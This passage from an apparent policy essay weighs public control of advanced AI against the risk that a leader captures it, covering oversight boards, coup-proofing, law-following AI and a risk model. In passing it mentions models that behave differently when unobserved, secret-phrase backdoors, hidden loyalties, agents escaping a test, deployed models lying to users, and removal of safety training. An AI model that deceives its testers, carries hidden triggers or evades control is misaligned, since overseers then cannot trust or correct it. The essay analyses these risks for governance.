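Teams would also report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. They would send urgent reports through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

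For slower disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a process borrowed from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would hear the employee's technical objection. A colleague could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous.

The board would consist of civilian experts with legal authority from Congress. A supermajority would have to approve each major stage, including the start of training, the first use inside the project, and any new access to data or systems. The plan also covers internal audits, technology for verifying treaties, limits on AI that does its own research, and a division to prepare for crises such as stolen weights or a power grab within the project.

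These rules make it easy to stop and hard to continue, which is sensible protection against accidents. They do less to prevent a president from misusing a model that already works. The most useful rule against such misuse is the vote on new access, because connecting the model to voter rolls or tax files would need a supermajority of the board.

However, the plan came out nine months before *Slaughter*. Deciding what a government laboratory may do with its own model looks very much like executive power, so a president could probably dismiss board members who voted no. The plan also sends its most urgent warnings to the president, so an engineer who thought the president was the danger would need a protected route to Congress or a court. Hastings-Woodhouse wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and notes that nobody has tested whether current law covers people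 who use dissent channels.

### Spreading control over several hands

Davidson and colleagues worry more about a leader using AI to seize power than about an accident. They would avoid a centralised project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks, and would "coup-proof" any that went ahead. They ask developers to prohibit their models from helping with coups and to let several independent groups test whether the models comply. Auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code for hidden loyalties. Security would have to stop even a developer's own senior executives from tampering with a model.

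Governments would write these demands into contracts and laws. They would also buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Congress would get its own technical staff, and several independent bodies would have access to the same capabilities as the leader.

The three researchers admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power. But they argue that no one person could remove some of them, such as terms of service that the technology itself enforces. To enforce terms this way, the supplier would have to run the model on its own servers and block forbidden requests. Anthropic's limits on military use, by contrast, existed only in a contract. A government that owned the developer would also control the servers.

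Buying from several suppliers has a similar weakness. It protects the buyer from a developer who has built a secret loyalty into one system, since the others wouldn't share it, but it doesn't protect the public from the buyer. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause applied to every supplier, so more suppliers wouldn't have produced stricter limits unless they had all refused the clause together.

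Giving Congress and the courts their own capable AI looks more durable. A president can't fire congressional staff or write Congress's contracts, and legislators could use their own models to examine what agencies were doing. But Congress and the courts would need a supplier outside the executive branch. If a centralised project were the only developer of advanced models, Congress would have to ask the executive branch for the tools to investigate it.

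Davidson's team also argues that leaders may consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. A leader who needs a year and the help of many people may never start. This seems to me too hopeful about a determined autocrat, but plausible for the more common politician who takes whatever is easy.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some safeguards could be built into the model itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse to break the law, even when the person in charge orders them to. It calls the alternative an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

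The article gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny an insolent prisoner his medicine. Going without it permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, but if an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue. The system isn't a "person" under the relevant law, the staff acted on false information, and the state may be immune.

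*Law-Following AI* proposes to close that gap by giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. Agents would have to respect core parts of criminal and constitutional law, but not obey every minor rule, and they could take some legal risk where the law was unclear. They would also have to pass a test before a government agency could use them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that Congress attach this condition to agencies' AI funding.

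Developers can't yet guarantee such obedience, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A model might behave lawfully while testers are watching and differently afterwards. Someone might also have trained it to ignore its limits when a user types a secret phrase.

It is also unclear whose reading of the law an AI agent should follow. In February 2025 Trump signed an order that makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. An agent that accepted those opinions as the law would refuse very little that a president wanted, but one that ignored them would overrule an elected leader based on its developer's view of the Constitution. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress can impose the requirement without violating the president's powers, but they expect the current Supreme Court to be receptive to the argument that it can't.

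Even an AI system that always obeyed the law would leave large gaps in protection. Lawmakers wrote most laws with human limits in mind, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a police officer may read one stranger's public posts, and an AI system that read everyone's might not break any law either. Leaders who weaken democracy also tend to change the law first. A law-following model in Hungary would have obeyed the new election rules because parliament had passed them.

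The main benefit is that anyone who wanted to give an illegal order would first have to have engineers retrain the model, and one of them could refuse or tell a journalist. A check that depends on a few engineers is much weaker than the one that existed before automation, which depended on thousands of officials, but it is better than none.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Published weights are the only safeguard on the list that no government can withdraw, because copies are already on other people's computers. If an official chatbot began to favour the ruling party, researchers could compare it with the earlier public version and show what had changed.

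The protection that published weights offer weakens quickly, because a government can keep the next model to itself. Two years later, its opponents would be working with an obsolete one. Published weights also help governments that want to use AI without a supplier monitoring them, as DOGE found with Meta's model.

Publishing a model is also dangerous because it is permanent. A developer who discovers that a published model can help people build biological weapons or hack into hospitals can't take it back. Safety training can be removed, as Pranav Gade and colleagues showed in 2023 when they removed it from Llama 2, a model that Meta had published, for less than $200. The safety case for public control rests largely on keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, so a government that fully adopted this safeguard would lose much of the safety benefit it wanted from control.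 Publishing only older models, after testing what they can do, would reduce the danger, but only the state would have the newest capabilities.

### Taking over the Sanders commission

Suppose Congress had passed Bernie Sanders's bill, and the commission that votes the public's half of the shares in each big AI company was operating. A new president from the other party, with a majority in both houses, wants to use the companies against opponents. The table is based on the bill's text and on company law in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, and it assumes the Senate acts quickly.

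| Step | Time needed | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The president dismisses all seven commissioners | A day | A court that decided the commission has no executive power |
| Friendly leaders in Congress supply names and the president nominates | Up to a week | A Speaker or Senate majority leader who refuses |
| The Senate confirms the nominees | Two to seven weeks | A few senators from the president's own party |
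| The new chair replaces the staff | A day | Very little, though the commission must approve the executive director |
| The commission replaces the public's directors | 10 to 60 days' notice for a meeting, or up to about a year | Private shareholders who refuse to help |
| Directors press managers to change a model or restrict who can use it | Days | Managers and engineers who refuse, leaks, outside tests |

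The fastest route takes about six weeks. The final ruling in Slaughter's lawsuit came 15 months after her dismissal, and she was out of office for nearly all of that time.

The first step, removing commissioners, is easy because the U.S. Senate bill protects them in the same words as the FTC's law, and the Supreme Court struck down the FTC's clause 11 days after Sanders introduced the bill. The commissioners could argue that they vote shares as any owner does and aren't executing a law. That argument might have a chance if the fund were separate from the government, but the bill puts the commission inside the Treasury and directs it to use its votes for worker welfare, public safety and other public goals.

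The president might be able to control the commission without asking the Senate to confirm anyone. The bill has no quorum rule, so one or two friendly commissioners whom the president had not removed could claim to act for all seven. Courts usually expect a majority of a body to be present when a law is silent, but lawyers could argue for months about whether that means a majority of all seven seats or only of the filled ones. The law on temporary appointments excludes members of boards that run independent agencies, but this commission would belong to the Treasury, so the president could also try to name acting commissioners.

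The rule that no more than four commissioners may come from one party would barely slow capture, because the other three could be loyalists who had never joined a party.

The bill's best obstacle to capture is that the public would hold exactly half the votes, while removing a sitting director usually takes more than half. Sanders probably didn't intend this as a safeguard. If the old directors wouldn't resign, the commission would have to wait for the next annual election or win over a private shareholder. One investor with a small stake could be enough, and a president who controls export licences and government contracts has a lot to offer an investor.

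Once its directors were in place, other parts of the bill would help the president. The clause that protects directors from lawsuits when they put public safety ahead of profit would also protect directors who denied the opposition a new model and called it a matter of public safety. Much of the enforcement of the ban on coordinating rival companies would fall to the Justice Department and the FTC, which both now answer to the president. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, but voters might still learn of a boardroom change up to three months late, and private pressure on a manager might never appear in a vote.

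### Quorums, long terms and their price

A better bill could slow this down. The Congressional Research Service lists tools that are still available after *Slaughter*, including quorum rules, supermajority votes and the Senate's right to reject nominees. If the commission needed five of its seven members to agree, the four from the president's party could not act alone. The president would still choose the other three, so a five-vote requirement works best when the opposition controls the Senate and can hold out for genuine dissenters. The opposition does not control the Senate in the stress test.

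A quorum rule would instead leave the commission unable to act if the president fired the commissioners and the Senate was slow to confirm replacements. Nobody could vote the public's shares, so the private owners would run the companies. Something similar happened to the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions and needs three members to decide cases. Trump fired one member in January 2025, which left two, and the board couldn't do most of its work for much of the year. For an AI commission, paralysis would be good if the danger came from the White House, but bad if a company were about to release a dangerous model that only the commission could block.

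Staggered terms would also help, at least in a country whose courts enforced them. The Sanders bill gives all seven commissioners five-year terms and doesn't stagger them. If the commissioners started together, their terms would end together, and in about four out of five presidential terms the president could replace the whole commission without firing anyone. With staggered 14-year terms, a president who started with no allies on the commission would need between six and eight years to get a majority.

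That delay would make AI policy less responsive to voters. If they elected a president who had promised to slow AI down, but an earlier government that wanted to speed it up had appointed most of the commission, the new president could do nothing about that majority for most of two terms. The *Slaughter* majority made this objection to independent agencies in general, and it is serious even for people who dislike the ruling. The problem is worse for AI because the subject changes so fast. A commissioner who began a 14-year term in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT existed, would have served until 2026.

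## Weighing safety gains against the risk of capture

Long terms of office and quorum rules slow capture, but nobody has designed a public body that a determined government couldn't eventually take over. Anyone who wants the state in charge of AI therefore has to decide how much extra risk of capture a gain in safety is worth.

Improving AI safety often conflicts with preventing capture. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay about ways the arrival of AGI could go wrong, sorts remedies by whether they increase control over AI or widen access to it. Letting only the government and trusted companies use the best models protects against some disasters but also concentrates power. Publishing research and widening access distributes power but weakens that protection.

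### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having several AGI projects under regulation with having the US government merge the country's projects into one or shut down all but the leader. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote the paper, also worked on the study of AI-enabled coups.

A single project would have no domestic rival to race, although teams inside it might still race one another. The safety gain could be modest, because regulation can slow competing companies too. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies scrutinise their rivals' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference.

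Merging American AI projects into one could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. Pooling chips might lengthen it, and a country with a long lead can pause with less risk of being overtaken. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy could slow the American one. Politicians who had promoted the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause when a pause was most needed.

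The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but would also be a more tempting target. A national effort might employ more people than the companies it replaced, which would give spies more people to recruit.

The effect on the concentration of power is much clearer. A single project would have no competitors to expose its misconduct or push it into selling its best models. It would probably also have closer ties to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The government could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, and ban the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a later government could drop them.

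Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They call this very uncertain and name several ways they could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure several projects at once, regulation might fail to restrain companies, or China might not speed up. Somebody might design a single project that resists abuse better than any plan they have seen.

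Regulation looks harder to achieve now than when Hadshar and Davidson wrote, since Trump rejected the industry's calls for it in September 2026. But that hardly strengthens the case for a national project under the same president. Hadshar and Davidson expect good regulation and a good national project to occur together, because both need a competent government. They think whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters much more than the number of projects.

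### If AI is likely to escape human control

Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from AI that pursues its own goals below 10%, and admit they haven't modelled how to weigh that risk against the concentration of power. In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one reader replied that their whole conclusion depends on that low figure. A dictator needs AI that obeys, but if the AI takes control itself, how careful the first company was matters more than how many others were close behind.

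Another reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls mean disaster. If each project had an independent 5% chance of disaster, the total risk would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. In the reader's made-up example for theft, a thief has a 50% chance of robbing a single project but only a 33% chance of robbing each of three. With three projects, the chance of at least one theft would be 70%.

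These calculations assume that projects fail independently. But companies use similar methods and copy one another, so several might make the same fatal mistake, or all might avoid it. In the same discussion, the two researchers replied that more projects also means more attempts at solving the problem. If one laboratory found a reliable way to control AI, or proved that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, it could change what all the others did. A rogue system might also do less harm if other, obedient systems were as powerful as it was.

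One of the two researchers later commented that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. By then, several companies had released models that blatantly lied to users, who complained but kept using them. This weakened the hope that customers would reward safer products.

There is still disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of such a scenario weakly plausible and argues that governments have to plan for it with incomplete information. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break out of a test, but that is far short of taking over a country.

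### Why some pessimists oppose a national project

The case for a single government project depends on more than how dangerous AI is, and even some of the most frightened researchers oppose one. Peter Barnett and his colleague Aaron Scher expect superintelligence to escape human control by default if companies build it soon, and Barnett's plan for halting training runs would give governments sweeping powers. Yet in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call a US national project too dangerous to pursue.

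They consider a project in which the government races to build superhuman AI and uses it to stop other countries from doing the same. The idea has official support. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a US commission on relations with China called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios by their dangers, including "lock-in", which means a harmful outcome that nobody can later change, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship:

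| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International system that can halt development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Compared with leaving development to lightly regulated companies, the only risk the national project reduces is misuse, because fewer people can get hold of a dangerous model. It makes war and lock-in more likely. The risk of losing control stays high because the work would be rushed.

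Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail:

- China overtakes it.
- Terrorists or rogue states get dangerous AI.
- A rival responds with war or sabotage.
- Progress stops because the chips or the training methods reach a limit.
- The AI escapes control.
- The AI works but gives no decisive advantage, perhaps because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
- The government fails to use it well, or somebody uses it to seize power.

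Even if each of the seven failures had only a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others, the project would have about a 48% chance of avoiding them all (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

The ratings are the judgement of two people who already favour an international halt and give no probabilities. They concede that officials could halt domestic AI more easily if there were fewer developers. But however great the danger from AI, a national project is justified only if it would reduce that danger. Their preferred halt also carries some political danger, since they warn that central control of computing creates a major risk of authoritarian rule.

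### A simple model of the trade-off

A small calculation can show where these people disagree. All the numbers in it are invented. "Catastrophe" means a disaster that AI causes, such as the loss of human control or an engineered pandemic, and "capture" means that a leader turns public control of AI against elections and rights. Public control is better when:

**cut in catastrophe risk > added capture risk × badness of capture relative to catastrophe**

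Suppose public control lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 7% but raises the risk of capture from 2% to 6%. Because it removes 3 percentage points of one risk and adds 4 of the other, public control is better only if capture is less than 75% as bad as catastrophe. If capture is half as bad, for example, the 4 added points count as 2, which is less than the 3 removed.

| Case | Catastrophe risk without public control | Share that public control removes | Cut, in points | Added capture risk, in points | Public control is better if capture is less than |
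|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 30% | 3 | 4 | 75% as bad |
| AI is fairly safe | 2% | 30% | 0.6 | 4 | 15% as bad |
| AI is very dangerous | 50% | 30% | 15 | 4 | 375% as bad |
| AI is very dangerous, but the state races too | 50% | 0% | 0 | 4 | Never better |
| Strong safeguards | 10% | 30% | 3 | 1 | 300% as bad |
| Weak safeguards | 10% | 30% | 3 | 12 | 25% as bad |

A figure above 100% means that public control would be worth having even if capture were as bad as catastrophe.

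The initial risk of an AI takeover can matter a great deal, since raising it from 2% to 50% moves the break-even from 15% to 375%. But the fourth case is close to Barnett and Scher's view of a national project. They think AI is extremely dangerous and that a government racing to build it would barely reduce the danger, so the initial risk makes no difference.

Safeguards against capture matter as much to the case for public control as the danger from AI does. Cutting the added risk of capture from 4 percentage points to 1 strengthens that case exactly as much as making public control four times better at preventing catastrophe.

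### Five terms of government

A legislature that creates a public AI body can influence who runs it at first, but not who runs it 20 years later. If each four-year term has a 10% chance of bringing in an illiberal government, the chance of at least one in five terms is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It would be 23% if the chance per term were 5%, and 67% if it were 20%.

Recent history gives reasons to think 10% is too low. According to the *Democracy Report 2026* from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates how democratic countries are, the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. V-Dem also counts nearly a quarter of the world's countries as backsliding in 2025, including Italy and the United Kingdom.

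Backsliding is much more common than the end of democracy. Kaufman (2025) cites research which found that the share of countries that were liberal democracies had fallen from 24% to 19% since 2010, while the share that were democracies of any kind was still near its record high. The risk that a government bullies broadcasters and the risk that it cancels elections therefore need separate probabilities.

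An illiberal government also has to succeed in taking over the AI body. The starting case added 4 points of capture risk over five terms, or about 0.8% per term. If one term in ten brings an illiberal government, the safeguards have to stop more than nine in ten of those governments to keep the risk that low. If the safeguards failed half the time, the chance of capture over five terms would be 23%. With the same 3-point cut in catastrophe risk, public control would then be better only if capture were less than about 13% as bad as catastrophe.

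That calculation is a little unfair to public control, because it assumes that an illiberal government couldn't use private AI companies. The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggests it could, so some of the 23% would exist even without public control. Still, a president with a friendly Congress could take over the commission in the Sanders bill in about six weeks, and it's hard to see such a body surviving nine out of ten hostile governments.

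The risk of capture grows the longer a public project lasts, but the safety benefit may not. If the most dangerous period is the few years in which AI overtakes people, the project would do most of its good then. This is an argument for temporary control. The chance of at least one illiberal government is 19% over two terms, compared with 41% over five. Forethought recommends that any AGI project likely to become very powerful have an explicitly interim structure, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years.

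An expiry date works only if the people in charge obey it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that people in authority may remove limits on their power when those limits become inconvenient.

### What changes if capture is permanent

A country that loses its democracy can often get it back. V-Dem finds that, of the slides towards autocracy that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023, 46% led to a breakdown of democracy and then a recovery, on average within five years of the slide's start. Not all of these recoveries lasted, and many people can die in five years under a dictator. But a temporary capture is less bad than human extinction, which nobody can reverse. As long as captured countries can recover, this difference favours public control.

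AI could free a ruler from the need for soldiers, workers and officials who might refuse to cooperate. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of states "more stable and totalitarian than any previous ones". Even the ruler's death might not end such a regime if the AI kept following the ruler's instructions or those of a chosen heir.

If a captured country has a 20% chance of recovering each year, capture lasts five years on average. If AI lowers that chance to 1%, capture lasts 100 years on average. If five years of capture is 5% as bad as catastrophe, and the harm grows in proportion to the length of capture, then 100 years of capture would be as bad as the catastrophe. In the starting case, where the break-even was 75%, public control would go from clearly better to worse, although neither the danger from AI nor the chance of capture had changed.

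Capture could be worse than catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson wrote in the discussion of their paper that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction, which would put the badness of dictatorship relative to extinction above 100%.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that the safest route may be to concentrate as much power over superintelligent AI (ASI) as possible in one place, because spreading it gives more people the chance to invent new weapons and competition for power makes rulers worse. A ruler with no rivals to fear might become kinder, but if the theory were wrong, nobody could correct the mistake.

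Permanent capture probably requires AI that can replace soldiers and police, which doesn't exist yet. Giving a public body control of AI development could therefore be a reasonable risk now but not in ten years, even if the body's rules stayed the same.

### The forms of control compared

The model asks the same things of every form of control, so it can compare forms that people usually debate separately. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each form works:

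| Form | Cut in catastrophe risk | Added capture risk | Recovery from capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public option | Small, mostly because officials learn how AI works | Small, while private models compete with it | Easy, because users can leave |
| Regulation | Possibly large, if it covers every serious developer | Small where published rules bind everyone, larger where officials decide case by case | Fairly easy, through courts or a new law |
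| Non-voting equity stake | Almost none | Small | Easy, by selling the shares |
| Equity stake with half the votes | Uncertain, because dividends reward haste | Medium to large | Harder, once loyal directors run the companies |
| Centralised US project | Uncertain, because it ends one race and may speed up another | Large | Hard, because one leader controls the best AI |
| International project | Possibly larger than for a US project | Medium, because several governments share control | Depends on whether the other members can enforce the rules |

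Regulation offers the most safety relative to the risk of capture, provided that the rules leave officials little discretion. In *Do You Trust the Government to Control AI?*, Brown (2026) quotes a Cato Institute analyst who worries that Trump's June order on AI testing gives the government a role in choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access, a role officials could use against a company they disliked. A law that applied the same tests to every company would make this harder.

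Government equity stakes in AI companies look much worse as a safety measure. A small stake without voting rights does not improve safety, while a large one with voting rights gives the government more political power and a financial reason to rush development.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argues that a company's dominance may also fade without state help. Facebook seemed permanent in the 2010s until teenagers left. If AI companies are similar, public ownership could outlast the private power that was supposed to justify it. But the comparison may be too comforting, because a leading AI company can use its models to build the next ones, and Facebook couldn't use its website that way.

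Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to keep the safety benefits of a single project without giving one president control of it. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and members would ban frontier training outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. But releasing the weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so an American president would have to persuade at least five other founding governments.

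To guard against an American president who ignored the vote, the proposal would also give each founder part of the encrypted weights and a kill switch for the data centres. But half the computing would still be in the United States, and nobody has tested whether a government with months to try could break these safeguards. The proposal favours this kind of project only tentatively, partly because it might concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

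Hadshar and Davidson suggest a different compromise. A central project could do only the expensive initial training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would stop domestic companies from racing to train bigger models while leaving users a choice of supplier. The plan would protect voters better from a slanted national chatbot than from a president who kept the newest model for private use.

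### Objections to the arithmetic

Nobody can measure most of these probabilities. There have been no AI takeovers to learn from, and informed estimates run from below 10% to Barnett and Scher's view that extinction is the likely result of staying on the current course. If the cut in catastrophe risk and the added capture risk could each be between 1 and 10 percentage points, the break-even could be anywhere from 10% to 1,000%. A politician could therefore choose plausible numbers to support either side. The model is mainly useful for finding where two people's estimates differ.

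The two risks also affect each other. A leader who captured an AI project might dismiss safety staff who objected to new orders, making an accident more likely. If half of all captures led to catastrophe in this way, 2 of the 4 points of added capture risk would become catastrophe risk. The overall cut in catastrophe risk would shrink from 3 points to 1, and the break-even would fall from 75% to 50%. The risks may also be impossible to separate in practice. *New 80k problem profile* mentions the complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could easily tell at the time which was in charge.

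Some safety measures also reduce the risk of capture. Tests for hidden loyalties could catch an AI that secretly serves a president as well as one that serves its own goals, and better security protects against both foreign thieves and insiders. Hadshar and Davidson recommend starting with measures like these, which would help whether there were one project or several.

A deeper objection is that some rights shouldn't go into such a sum at all. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a government may restrict basic liberties only to protect liberty itself, not to make people better off in other ways. The sum can also hide who bears the losses. If a captured AI system took the vote away from 2% of citizens, the loss would look small when averaged over the whole population, although it would be nearly total for those people. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree whenever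 somebody has unchecked power over them, even if that person treats them well. By his standard, a centralised project without working checks would do harm even before any leader misused it.

People who would accept more state control can answer that a catastrophe also destroys rights, because the people it kills can no longer vote or speak. Even Robert Nozick, who thought a person's rights strictly limit what others may do to them, left open whether those limits still hold when the alternative is a moral catastrophe. Objections based on rights are therefore much stronger when a government wants to make AI slightly safer than when it has good evidence of a disaster that only it can prevent.
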